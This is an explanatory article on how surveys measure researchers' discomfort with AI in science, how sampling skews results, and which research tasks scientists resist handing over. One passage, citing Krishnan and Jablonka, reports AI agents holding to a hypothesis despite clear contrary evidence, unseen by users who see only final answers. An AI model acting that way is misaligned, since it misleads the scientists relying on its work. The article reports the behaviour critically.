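# Discomfort with using AI to speed up science, and whether it will fade

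## What counts as discomfort with AI in science, and how is it measured?

Many scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) in their research but distrust it. In surveys by the academic publisher Wiley, the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, Futurism reported, while the share worried about hallucinations (invented facts that a model presents as true) rose from 51% to 64%. Because the two 2025 figures add up to 126%, at least 26% of respondents must have both used AI and worried about hallucinations. Aiken et al. (2026) cite another international survey, in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% the year before. Only 22% of its American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

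Worrying about AI's errors is different from being uncomfortable using it. A researcher who worries about errors may be comfortable using a tool whose errors she knows how to catch, and a researcher who has never found an error may still dislike using it. What a survey can establish depends on what AI was used for, which question the surveyors asked, and who replied.

### What AI does in research in late 2026

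AI-assisted science is research in which an AI system does part of the work, from searching the literature to producing a result. Two kinds of AI system do most of this work. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, produces text, code or images on request. Specialised models each perform one scientific task, such as predicting protein structures.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google and Google DeepMind, combined 15 million interactions with Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of over 600 scientists. Scientists used generative AI mostly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, data and classifications. Nearly half of those surveyed used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them just under seven hours a week. They also reported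 that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing and that they spent a lot of time checking AI output.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers, found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) that requests for the AI to carry out a whole piece of research on its own made up 0.4%.

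Some systems go much further, such as the automated laboratory for studying brewer's yeast that Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced in September 2026. Researchers gave the system information on the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with the results of earlier studies. It then chose biological questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the outcomes and revised its hypotheses (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). The Chalmers team expects such systems to assist scientists for now, not replace them.

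The same month, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, announced a first discovery from its molecular biology laboratory. A system of 950 Claude agents had run for 21 hours and flagged a repeating pattern of DNA around a known enzyme. Biologists disputed the word "discovery", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review. One said that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what the cluster does. Another, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern. He had used Claude regularly and wondered whether Anthropic had learned from his conversations, which the company denies. He said he would stop using Claude.

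Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, counts several AI systems whose findings laboratories have confirmed, but describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still often anecdotal. Testing is the slow part, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* makes the same point about drug discovery, where AI can propose candidate molecules far faster than anyone can test them. So people answering a survey question about "AI in research" may picture different things, such as a grammar check, a weather model or a robot running its own experiments.

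### Five things that surveys measure

Surveys in this field measure at least five different things, and headlines often report one as if it were another. The table gives a sample question for each, along with an invented biologist's answers.

| Measure | Sample question | The biologist's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption: using a tool, whatever one thinks of it | How often do you use generative AI in your research? | Every day, to write code |
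| Acceptance: judging a use legitimate, whether or not one does it oneself | Is it acceptable for researchers to draft papers with generative AI? | Yes, if they disclose it |
| Comfort: how at ease a person feels about a use | How would you feel about drafting your own papers this way? | Uneasy |
| Trust in the results | Would you trust a finding less if generative AI had analysed the data? | Yes, until someone had checked it |
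| Willingness to fund | Should public money pay for research that uses generative AI? | Yes |

These answers don't contradict each other. A pollster who asked the biologist only about adoption would count her as an enthusiast, and one who asked only about comfort or trust would count her as a sceptic. A taxpayer could give the opposite answers if he has never used a chatbot, feels no unease about AI, and doesn't want to pay for it.

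Adoption figures depend on how a survey defines use, even though adoption looks like the easiest of the five to measure. "Have you used AI?" and "Do you use AI every day?" produce very different percentages from the same people. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), which analyses a 2025 survey of scientists who program, counted people who had given up on generative AI as non-adopters and asked them separate questions. Only current users described how they checked the output and how confident they were. This design is sensible for studying verification, but the confidence ratings leave out the people most likely to have lost confidence.

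Researchers may think well of AI without using it. In Wiley's earlier survey, more than half of researchers thought AI was more efficient for certain tasks, while 45% of the first 1,043 respondents used it, according to The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds*. To measure acceptance, surveyors have to ask about it directly, preferably for each use. *PaperTok* (2026), a study of short science videos made with generative AI, asked people "how acceptable do you find the use of AI tools" separately for background research, scripts, visuals and audio.

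Strictly, discomfort means a low rating on a question about comfort, but surveys seldom ask about feelings. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of 189 surveys of public opinion on AI from 2014 to 2023. Of the questions, 88% concerned what people know, believe or judge, 7% what they do, and 4% what they feel. The surveys cover AI in general, not science in particular, but the imbalance probably carries over, so that much of the evidence cited for discomfort with AI in science is about acceptance, trust or expected quality. A King's College London team surveyed 2,055 UK adults about AI in general and found that experience with it does not equate to comfort, as reported in Roar News' *The Imminent Burst*.

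Trust in the results is harder to pin down, because scientists mean several things by it. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, interviewed 17 scientists about AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks with some independence. Its *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026) lists validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency as separate parts of trust. A correct answer may still be unusable if nobody can inspect how the agent reached it, or if the agent opened confidential files to get it. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 15 researchers thought aloud as they worked. Ten used AI only for low-stakes tasks and did the core of the science themselves. Some hesitated over factually accurate output because it seemed shallow. Both groups are small, so they show what scientists can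 mean by distrust but give little evidence of how common it is.

Willingness to fund research is mainly a question for the public, whose taxes pay for much of it. *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research* surveyed 1,465 people in the UK and found that 77% supported public funding for scientific research in general, but 42% did when it involved generative AI. Between 34% and 40% would trust the science and the scientists less if generative AI were used. These figures imply that some people who did not support the funding would not lose trust, and someone could also lose some trust and still support the funding.

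### Who answers

Whether a survey result applies beyond the people who answered depends on how they came to be in the sample. In a probability sample, researchers draw participants at random from a population, which lets them generalise to that population. A self-selected sample consists of whoever chose to respond. Quota samples fall between the two, because surveyors recruit volunteers but match them to the population on traits such as age and sex, or weight the answers afterwards. "Nationally representative" can describe either a quota sample or a random one.

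Of the 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had sampling information, only 18% used probability (random) samples. Of the rest, 43% of the total recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments, and 39% made some adjustment.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. In a group of 10,000 scientists, 4,500 (45%) feel uncomfortable with colleagues using generative AI. Most people on either side do not feel strongly. A scientific society emails all of them a survey link. Three in ten of those with strong views reply, compared with one in fifty of the others.

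| Group | Scientists | Share who reply | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly uncomfortable | 2,000 | 30% | 600 |
| Mildly uncomfortable | 2,500 | 2% | 50 |
| Mildly at ease | 5,000 | 2% | 100 |
| Strongly in favour | 500 | 30% | 150 |

The society receives 900 replies, 650 of them from uncomfortable scientists, and announces that 72% of scientists are uncomfortable with AI. A pollster who got answers from everyone in a random sample of 1,000 of the same scientists would report about 45%, give or take three points. The two figures differ because people with strong views make up a quarter of the population but five-sixths of the replies.

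A bigger mailing would not help. If the society wrote to 100,000 scientists with the same mix of opinions, it would get 9,000 replies and the same 72%. A survey can also underestimate discomfort. If an AI company sent the invitation to the same 10,000 people, and those strongly uncomfortable ignored it at the same rate as the lukewarm, 90 of the 340 replies would come from uncomfortable scientists, or 26%. Selecting scientists at random would not help if most of them declined, because replies at the rates in the table would again give 72%.

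Surveys of scientists often rely on self-selected samples. *Science at the Frontier* reports that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. As EconoTimes pointed out, the respondents were 250 people who had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then opted into a survey about AI, so the figure describes only those 250 keen users. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) recruited through mailing lists in the research team's professional networks, which reaches many fields at low cost but leaves the response to interest and chance. Better samples are possible. Arizona State University researchers have run a nationally representative survey of scientists in the United States, though it covered science policy, not AI.

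### What the question names

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a national probability sample of American adults about "AI science" and AI scientists, and compared the answers with views of science in general and of climate science. The sample is strong, but the questions are about the field that builds AI, so the answers don't measure discomfort with using AI in research. Someone may admire that field and still object to a biologist who lets a chatbot write up her results.

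Asking people about "AI" alone is a problem because they take the word to mean different things. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, therefore described 17 specific technologies to the British public and asked about each. The two institutes used this method again in November 2024, when NatCen, a British research organisation, asked its probability-based panel about named uses. The choice of label does not always have a large effect. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which replacing "AI" with "robots" barely changed which applications people thought used the technology. However, that experiment predates ChatGPT and tested what people thought the words covered, not whether they approved.

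In surveys about research, it probably matters more whether a question asks about "AI", "generative AI" or a named task. The drop from 77% to 42% in the UK funding survey concerns generative AI, so it does not measure views of specialised models that predict protein structures. Scientists' use of AI also differs clearly by task, and an average across tasks would hide those differences. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), the publisher Springer Nature's announcement of a white paper based on more than 10,400 responses, reports that nearly 50% often used AI for gathering information and for editing. Use was lower for reviewing papers.

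Reporting can distort the results of even a well-worded question. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British government survey in which 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two were equal. Reporting only that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one would be accurate but would leave out the largest group.

### Three ways for discomfort to fade

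Discomfort with AI in science could fade in three different ways, and the sections that follow test all three.

People may change their minds. A chemist who felt uneasy about AI-written code in 2024 might feel fine about it in 2028, perhaps because the tools improved or she got used to them. To see this directly, surveyors have to ask the same people the same question more than once. Two surveys of different people can show that the average changed, but not whether individuals changed their minds.

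The average can also shift without anyone changing their mind, when older members of a group leave and younger ones with different views join. This is called cohort replacement. Suppose 60% of the older half of a field and 30% of the younger half object to a use of AI, so 45% object overall. Once the older half retires, the figure falls to 30% if the newcomers share the views of today's younger half. Evidence for this comes from answers broken down by age or career stage over several years, because the younger people in a single survey might come to think like the older ones as they age.

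Or people may stop noticing the tool. Once an AI feature is built into a search engine or a statistics package, users may no longer think of it as AI, and they will have other tools in mind when they answer a question about "AI in research". *PaperTok*'s question about trust included the answer "I didn't know AI was used until now". A scientist who would choose that answer has no discomfort to report, but she hasn't accepted the use of AI, and she may object once she finds out. Surveyors can test for this by asking about the task itself, with and without saying that AI performs it.

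## What do researchers say about AI in their work?

In a poll of 1,907 scientists by the journal Nature (2026), 48% felt broadly negative towards AI tools, 30% positive and 22% neutral. Many felt pressure to use the tools anyway. Most respondents (63%) said that the risks of using large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and similar tools to analyse data and scientific literature outweigh the benefits. Yet only 34% never used AI in their research, while 25% used it every day, 26% weekly and 15% monthly.

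The last figures mean that 66% used AI at least monthly. If everyone answered both questions, at least 29% of respondents used some form of AI while believing that the risks of analysing data and literature with tools like LLMs outweigh the benefits. This is not necessarily inconsistent, since a scientist can distrust a chatbot's summary of the literature and still use the chatbot to fix her English. Respondents saw AI as useful for overcoming language barriers, and they tended to prefer specialised models to general-purpose LLMs.

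The poll's respondents were less negative about AI's effect on science than about AI itself. Only 31% said it was harming research, 23% said it was helping, and nearly half said the effect depended on how people used it. So at least 17% felt negative about AI but did not say it was harming science overall.

Specialised models have critics too. Irene Kaplow, a computational biologist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that researchers aren't sceptical enough. She often uses AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the effects of genetic mutations. Its developers trained it only on human and mouse data, and it performs less well on other species, but she knows of colleagues who use it on them.

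The poll drew responses from 75 countries, with 38% of respondents from the United States. Nature posted it on its website, on social media and in its email newsletter, so the sample was self-selected. The poll shows that many scientists dislike AI, but not what share of all scientists do.

### Fear of being left behind

Nearly 60% of the poll's respondents thought they would fall behind if they did not use AI tools in their work. One of them, Alexander Gibson, is a PhD candidate in Brisbane who studies clinical prediction models. He described a "passive push" towards AI, because the tools are supposed to make everything more efficient. He had an LLM extract data from PDF articles, which would have been difficult by hand. This made his project feasible, but the LLM made mistakes, and he did not think the quality of the work had improved.

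Publication records suggest that the fear has some basis. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, and his colleagues analysed more than 40 million papers from four decades of natural science. Scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became research leaders nearly 1.5 years earlier, according to the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*. The comparison can't show how much of the gap AI caused, because scientists with more money or better collaborators may both adopt AI sooner and publish more. Most of the four decades also came before chatbots, so these careers were mostly built on older kinds of machine learning.

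Physics World (2026) reported that the same analysis found AI narrows the focus of research as a whole. A scientist may therefore have good reason to use a tool she thinks is bad for science. Suppose 100 laboratories compete for 20 grants, and reviewers favour those with the most papers. A laboratory that uses AI to write more papers improves its chances, whatever the others do. If all 100 use it, there are still only 20 grants, and the reviewers have far more to read. Any laboratory that stopped on its own would fall behind, so all might continue even if each would prefer that nobody used AI.

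Heavy workloads can push people towards AI even without competition. In *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use*, Whitford (2026) reports that the American Association of University Professors found that few faculty members had embraced AI enthusiastically and many used it begrudgingly to cope with shrinking institutional support. Some professors refused to use it for moral or practical reasons.

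The 60% of scientists in the Nature poll who expected to fall behind without AI don't necessarily use it out of fear. Someone who loves AI may expect this too, as she would without a computer. Anywhere from about 7% to 48% of respondents could have both felt negative about AI and expected to fall behind. Still, adoption is weak evidence of acceptance, because some people adopt tools they would rather do without.

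### What other surveys found

The largest survey with a well-defined population comes from Germany. In June 2024 the Max Planck Society, which does mostly basic research, and the Fraunhofer Society, which does applied research, invited all their employees to answer anonymous questions about AI tools in general. The 6,215 researchers who completed the survey were broadly representative of the two organisations, according to the Max Planck Society's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025). Of these, 40.6% saw more opportunities than risks in AI's effect on society, and 22.2% saw more risks. In the Nature poll, by contrast, people with negative feelings outnumbered those with positive ones by about three to two.

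The two groups used AI about equally often, despite their different opinions. In the German survey, 25.9% used it at least daily, almost the same share as in the Nature poll two years later. A smaller share of the German respondents never used AI, 22.2% against 34% in the Nature poll. Since AI use among researchers grew quickly between the two surveys, one would expect the later one to find fewer non-users. The Nature poll may have attracted an unusual number of them, or German research institutes may have been early adopters.

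The German researchers most often said that legal uncertainty (17.6%), lack of knowledge (17.4%) and a lack of suitable tools (16.6%) limited their use of AI. Employers could address all three. The survey also tested how well researchers could use an LLM by showing them a picture of a visual phenomenon and having them write a prompt asking an LLM to identify it. A prompt counted as successful if the LLM gave the right answer or suggested uploading the picture at least once in ten attempts. Only 21% of researchers wrote a successful prompt, so many of the opinions in the survey came from people who could not yet get good results from the tools.

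Ithaka S+R, a research organisation that studies higher education, surveyed 4,003 academic researchers in the United States in late 2025. Its report, *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment* (2026), concludes that AI is "producing deep divisions among researchers", but that they share a basic commitment to telling readers, editors or funders about their use of AI. However, nearly half of journal authors do not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). The researchers in the Ithaka S+R survey also spread responsibility for governing AI across the whole research system, which Ithaka S+R warns may leave gaps in accountability.

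Ithaka S+R invited over 200,000 people to take the survey, according to its announcement, *The US Researcher Survey 2025 Is Open* (2025), and about 2% took part. That is a very low response rate, but the survey also covered funding, academic freedom and research integrity, so people with strong opinions about AI had less reason to reply than they would have had to a survey about AI alone.

In summer 2026, the American Institute of Physics (AIP), a federation of physical science societies, asked 2,106 people from its member organisations to pick up to three of the most important issues for science and engineering. *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that 74% picked federal funding, 61% public trust in science and 49% AI. Most of those who picked AI said it could be both beneficial and detrimental, so the 49% is the share who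 consider AI an important issue, not, as the headline might suggest, the share who fear or dislike it.

Microbiologists sounded much more positive in the Microbiology Society's *What do microbiologists think about artificial intelligence (AI)?* (2026). In a survey launched in March 2026, 79% of respondents used AI in their research and 73% expected it to have a positive effect on that research, while 8% expected a negative one. However, only 63 people replied, so the 73% is about 46 people and the 8% is five. The society did not choose them at random, and even a random sample of 63 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way on the 73%.

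These microbiologists also named risks, including over-reliance on AI, loss of critical thinking and writing skills, and papers containing fabricated data or references. More than half (54%) wanted to use AI more than they did, while 35% did not. Subscription costs were among the barriers for those who wanted to use it more.

Springer Nature, the publisher of Nature, ran a much bigger survey in March 2026 with Fudan University and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science, collecting 10,480 responses from 117 countries or economies. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* reports that nearly two-thirds of respondents were satisfied with AI for finding relevant content, though concerns remained about the accuracy of its recommendations. General-purpose models made up 75.9% of the tools respondents mentioned. Only 11% said their institution paid for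 their main AI tool, and most used free tools or paid for one themselves. Researchers who spend their own money on AI must expect some benefit, which could be better research or just keeping up with colleagues.

### The AI companies' own studies

The most positive result comes from an OpenAI survey by Liao and colleagues, in which 98% of respondents said AI will speed up discovery in their field. The most common reason they gave was faster completion of research tasks. But according to EconoTimes, the respondents had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then volunteered for the survey. Both steps favour people who already find the product useful.

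The same study examined over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on the company's plan for researchers. These records show what people did, so they avoid some of the problems of asking for opinions. The academics followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests, to ask for clarification, checks or changes, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. This suggests that even keen users don't simply accept the AI's output. The records don't cover scientists who are not on the plan.

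In Google's survey, which Codreanu and colleagues carried out with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, almost twice the share of scientists used AI every day as in the Nature poll a few months earlier. The gap could exist without any change in the profession if the Google survey mainly reached regular AI users. The definition of AI may also matter. The Google team counted any form of AI, and its respondents used specialised models about as much as coding assistants.

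The Google survey mostly covered use and productivity, so it is a poor guide to how comfortable scientists are with AI. Respondents did report problems, such as having to check AI output and a shift towards safer research questions. They also said they put most of the time AI saved back into research.

Anthropic also surveyed 1,260 social scientists. By February and March 2026, more than 80% had tried AI chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run code, according to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026).

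### Why the answers range from mostly negative to almost wholly positive

The surveys differ as much in their questions as in their answers. The table lists those that reported how many people leaned each way. It includes a survey of 1,057 US faculty members by the American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University, published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026).

| Survey | What it asked about | Positive | Negative |
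|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Whether AI will speed up discovery in one's field | 98% | 2% at most |
| Microbiology Society | Effect of AI on one's own research | 73% | 8% |
| Max Planck Society | Opportunities and risks of AI for society | 40.6% | 22.2% |
| Nature | Feelings about AI | 30% | 48% |
| Nature | Effect of AI on science | 23% | 31% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Future effect of generative AI on one's field | One in five | Nearly half |

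One person could count as positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. Speed is the easiest benefit to acknowledge, because someone can expect faster discovery and still think the drawbacks are too great, so the 98% doesn't measure approval.

The faculty survey shows how much a question's context can affect the answers. The survey dealt mostly with teaching. According to Watson, in *Faculty Express Deep Concern Over AI's Impact on Higher Education*, 95% of respondents warned that generative AI would make students rely on it too much, and 78% said cheating had increased on their campus. People who have just been thinking about cheating are likely to view AI's effect on their field more negatively than people who have just been asked how many hours it saves them.

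A single scale from positive to negative can also hide what people think. *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) in the research process* (2024) instead asked 2,534 researchers at Danish universities about 32 specific uses, and whether each was good research practice. Their answers fell into three clusters, in which generative AI was a workhorse, a language assistant only, or a way to accelerate research. Someone in the language-assistant cluster approves of AI for polishing English and little else, so she could reasonably call herself positive, negative or neutral in a poll.

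Differences in who answered probably matter just as much. OpenAI heard from people seeking more of its product, whereas anyone annoyed by AI could click on the Nature poll. The German survey started from a complete list of staff, which makes its sample more trustworthy than the other two. But it covers only two organisations and is over two years old, so its respondents had not used the much stronger models released since.

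Even without dishonesty, a survey's sponsor can influence who is invited, which questions they answer and which result goes in the title. Liao and colleagues all work for OpenAI, Liao as a paid contractor, and they had ready access to OpenAI's customers. Publishers also have an interest in the results, since some of them are developing AI tools for researchers. Elsevier promoted its 2025 survey by saying that researchers see AI as transformative "if given right tools" (Price, 2025, *Elsevier Releases Findings From Global Survey of 3200 Researchers*).

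But money doesn't fully explain the results. Springer Nature owns the journal whose poll found 48% negative, and it also published the white paper that emphasised how deeply AI has become part of research. The journal's poll was run by journalists and asked about feelings, while the white paper reported a publisher's survey of working habits. Their findings are closer than the headlines suggest, because in both, many researchers use AI and many doubt its reliability.

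### Fields, countries and career stages

In a 2025 survey of 1,017 researchers, mathematicians were more likely than researchers in other fields to say that they did not plan to use AI at all (described for Springer Nature by Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026, in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*). AI has since proved major theorems, so mathematicians' answers may have changed. In Wiley's first survey, computer scientists were among the most likely to use AI.

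Biomedical researchers were cautious in 2024. Over 60% had experimented with generative AI, but most of these used it sparingly or had stopped, mainly because of concerns about accuracy, according to Library Learning Space's summary of an earlier Ithaka S+R survey. Ithaka S+R thought that adoption might plateau, but no later survey described here shows a plateau. Of the 63 microbiologists who volunteered for the 2026 survey, 79% used AI, but that sample can't establish how far biology has moved since 2024.

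Researchers' use of AI differs more clearly between countries than their attitudes do. In Wiley's first survey, 59% of researchers in China and 57% in Germany used AI in their research, compared with 44% in the rest of the world, as infoDOCKET (2025) reported. If German researchers adopted AI earlier than most, the greater optimism in the German survey than in the Nature poll may not extend to other countries. Americans gave 38% of the answers to the Nature poll, so its average partly reflects American opinion.

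Younger researchers use AI more. In Springer Nature's white paper, around 48% of researchers with less than three years' experience often used AI to gather information and improve or edit papers, compared with around 34% of those with 20 or more years. The German survey found the same pattern by age. In the survey that Trivedi and colleagues described, 87% of PhD students and 82% of early-career academics said they would be likely to follow, recommend or submit to a journal that had integrated AI, while senior academics were more cautious.

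Younger researchers could be using AI more out of fear rather than enthusiasm, because they are still competing for permanent jobs and have the most to lose from falling behind. A 2024 survey of over 2,000 researchers, reported in Library Journal (2024), found generational differences that its organisers had not expected, and sorted respondents into eight groups by attitude. Career stage therefore predicts how often people use AI better than it predicts what they think of it.

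Women in the German survey were less familiar with AI tools than men and used them less for research. The team attributed the gap to familiarity, not to ability or negative beliefs about AI. Women who used the tools found them as helpful as men did. Low use is therefore not necessarily a sign of disapproval.

### What holds for the whole profession

The safest conclusions from these surveys are those that hold across samples that probably lean in opposite directions, because averaging the results would not make up for the lack of a random sample of the world's scientists. One is that most scientists probably now use AI in some part of their work, since two-thirds of respondents used it at least monthly even in the Nature poll, which attracted many critics. Another is doubt about AI's accuracy, which publishers and AI companies also found among the users they surveyed.

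The share of scientists who are uncomfortable with AI is much less certain. The German survey's 22% and the Nature poll's 48% suggest a large minority, but they come from different questions, and the true figure could lie outside that range. None of this evidence shows that most scientists dislike AI, and the OpenAI survey doesn't show that nearly all welcome it.

Better evidence is possible without surveying millions of people. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (2025) listed everyone who had published in 50 sociology journals over five years, then contacted a random sample of them, along with everyone who had written a computational article. *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024) recruited verified authors through Semantic Scholar, an open database of publications in many fields. Asking a random sample of authors from such a database the Nature poll's question about feelings, and reminding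 them several times to reply, would give a far better estimate of how researchers feel about AI than any survey so far.

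## Which research tasks do scientists resist handing to AI, and why?

PhD students are more comfortable letting AI search and summarise the literature than letting it write their papers, analyse their data or design their experiments. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (Angelini and Lyrvall, 2026) analysed responses to Nature's 2025 Graduate Survey from 3,785 PhD students in medicine, health sciences and STEM subjects across 107 countries. Nature asked how comfortable they were using "AI tools (e.g. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude)" for five research tasks, so the answers concern generative AI, not specialised models.

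Half of the students were uncomfortable using AI to write a research article, and half were uncomfortable using it to collect and analyse data. Summarising literature was the only task most students (52%) were comfortable using AI for. These percentages don't show whether some students dislike every use or whether different students object to different ones. To find out, Angelini and Lyrvall used latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding hidden groups in survey answers.

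The method assumes that respondents belong to a few groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. One group might nearly always answer "very uncomfortable", for example. The researchers don't specify these patterns in advance. A computer searches for the group sizes and patterns that would make the real answers most likely, and estimates the probability that each student belongs to each group. Angelini and Lyrvall tried one to five groups and scored each version on its fit to the answers, its simplicity and how clearly it separated the groups, with lower scores being better. Four groups scored 57,453, just ahead of five (57,713) and well ahead of three (59,860).

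The largest group, 44% of the students, was fairly comfortable using AI to track and summarise literature but less comfortable using it for the other tasks. Angelini and Lyrvall call this group "division of labour". Another 34% were uncomfortable across the tasks ("status quo"), 16% were comfortable across them ("all-purpose"), and 7% mostly answered "don't know" ("undecided"). The table gives the share of students who were very or somewhat comfortable with each task, leaving out the undecided group.

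| Task | All students | Division of labour | Status quo | All-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising literature | 52% | 60% | 25% | 94% |
| Tracking literature | 43% | 48% | 22% | 84% |
| Writing a research article | 31% | 33% | 8% | 77% |
| Designing experiments | 30% | 36% | 7% | 76% |
| Collecting and analysing data | 29% | 33% | 8% | 74% |

The largest group's objections are milder than its name suggests. A third of its members were comfortable using AI to write, while 36% were comfortable and 33% uncomfortable using it to design experiments. They also rarely chose the strongest answers, so the method may have partly sorted students by how strongly they express their opinions. The preference for handing literature tasks to AI is better supported, because all three groups in the table share it.

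Angelini and Lyrvall then compared each group with the division-of-labour group. Students who used AI daily or weekly in their research had about 85% lower odds of being uncomfortable throughout than students who never used it. For STEM students, the same odds were 36% higher than for medical and health students. Students in the first two years of a PhD did not differ detectably from those further on, so having useful AI tools from the start had apparently not made the newer students more comfortable.

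The same calculation shows differences that Angelini and Lyrvall don't discuss. Native English speakers, whom they identified by nationality, had almost three times the odds of being uncomfortable throughout, perhaps because they benefit less from AI's help with English. Men's odds were about a third lower than other students'. Students aged 34 or under had 35% higher odds than older ones, the opposite of what we would expect if each new generation of scientists were more relaxed about AI.

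A single survey can't show whether using AI makes students more comfortable with it or whether comfortable students use it more. The students also chose to take part, so the group sizes describe only the respondents, not PhD students in general. Nature asked students how comfortable they were, but not about acceptance or the reasons for their answers.

In Ai2's interviews with 17 scientists, published in November 2026, the interviewees mostly wanted AI agents for time-consuming work, such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and administration, which would leave more time for fieldwork, mentoring or new ideas. This need not conflict with the PhD students' discomfort about data, because "collecting and analysing data" covers both reformatting 10,000 files, which is a chore, and choosing which measurements to exclude, which can decide the result.

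Several interviewees checked AI answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle mistakes in confidently worded answers, and about tools that find only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concluded that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out and whether it followed the method they asked for. It has proposed tests for this, such as checking whether an agent reviewing the literature overlooks contradictory evidence.

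In some physical tasks, scientists have no chance to check an AI's work afterwards. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who work in laboratories or in the field, including a neuroscientist who implants sensors in the brains of rodents. The stakes in such surgery are too high to risk an AI error. AI also lacks much of the craft that scientists learn by practice, such as how to get cells to grow. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, scientists can now pass on some of this craft by writing instruction files for their AI agents.

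### Errors and the time it takes to find them

Anoop Krishnan of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi and Kevin Jablonka of Friedrich Schiller University Jena tested how AI agents work through scientific problems, not just their final answers. Krishnan told Science News that the agents kept their hypothesis and plan even when clear evidence showed that a line of investigation was wrong (*AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). A scientist who sees only the final answer can't tell that this has happened. Jablonka said that scientists usually can't trust a result without trusting the process that led to it.

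Checking can also use up the time that AI saves. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* drew responses in summer 2025 from 868 scientists who program, nearly all in the United States. Of those who did not regularly use generative AI for programming, 210 explained why in their own words. Among these, 40 mentioned accuracy and 41 said the tools saved no time or took extra time. One had wasted hours because ChatGPT had written code that called a nonexistent function.

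Checking AI's work can seem less worthwhile as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a literature review contains 60 AI-written statements, and a scientist needs ten minutes to check each one against its source, or ten hours in total. If one statement in ten is wrong, she finds six mistakes and is glad she looked. If only one of the 60 is wrong, she may not bother checking next time, even though a single mistake could overturn her conclusion.

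Some users may already be skipping the checks. In the same survey, scientists who accepted more than 100 lines of generated code at a time felt the most productive. Those with less programming experience also tended to feel more productive, as did those who used practices such as testing and code review less. They may have been right, since beginners could benefit most, but people who don't look for errors will also feel they are saving time.

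The best reply to this objection is that developers can make AI's work easier to check. In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of an AI agent that helped scientists analyse complex data, participants would rely on the agent if it gave sources, described its steps and let them intervene. They could read the agent's plan before it wrote any code, or follow a link to see whether the source supported the recommendation, though a citation doesn't show what the agent left out.

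### Losing skills, and the pleasure of using them

Even an AI tool that never made mistakes could leave scientists less able to do the work themselves. Of the 210 non-users, 45 cited self-reliance, one of the two most common reasons given. They wanted to understand their code and thought they would not learn it well if AI wrote it. An early-career biologist told Ai2 much the same, and was limiting AI use while learning skills to teach future students.

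Experiments support this worry, though mostly outside science. Angelini and Lyrvall cite one in which high-school students practised mathematics with a general-purpose chatbot. The students did better with it but worse when they later had to work without it. The coding survey cites a randomised experiment at Anthropic in which programmers who used an AI assistant became worse at understanding concepts and at reading and debugging code, and weren't significantly faster on average.

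The participants in both experiments were still learning a skill. A scientist who has analysed data for 20 years may lose little by delegating the analysis, but a PhD student does it partly to learn how analyses go wrong. NWQuantum's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* makes this point about doctoral students in mathematics, who develop their intuition by spending years on the details of technical arguments. If AI supplies the arguments, the students may never develop that intuition.

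Better-designed tools can prevent some of the harm. In the high-school experiment, a version of the chatbot with safeguards for teaching largely avoided it. People also give up skills without regret when machines take over for good. Few scientists could extract a square root by hand, and hardly any need to. But AI, unlike a calculator, needs supervising. A scientist who supervises it must recognise a bad analysis, and she probably learned to do so by carrying out analyses herself.

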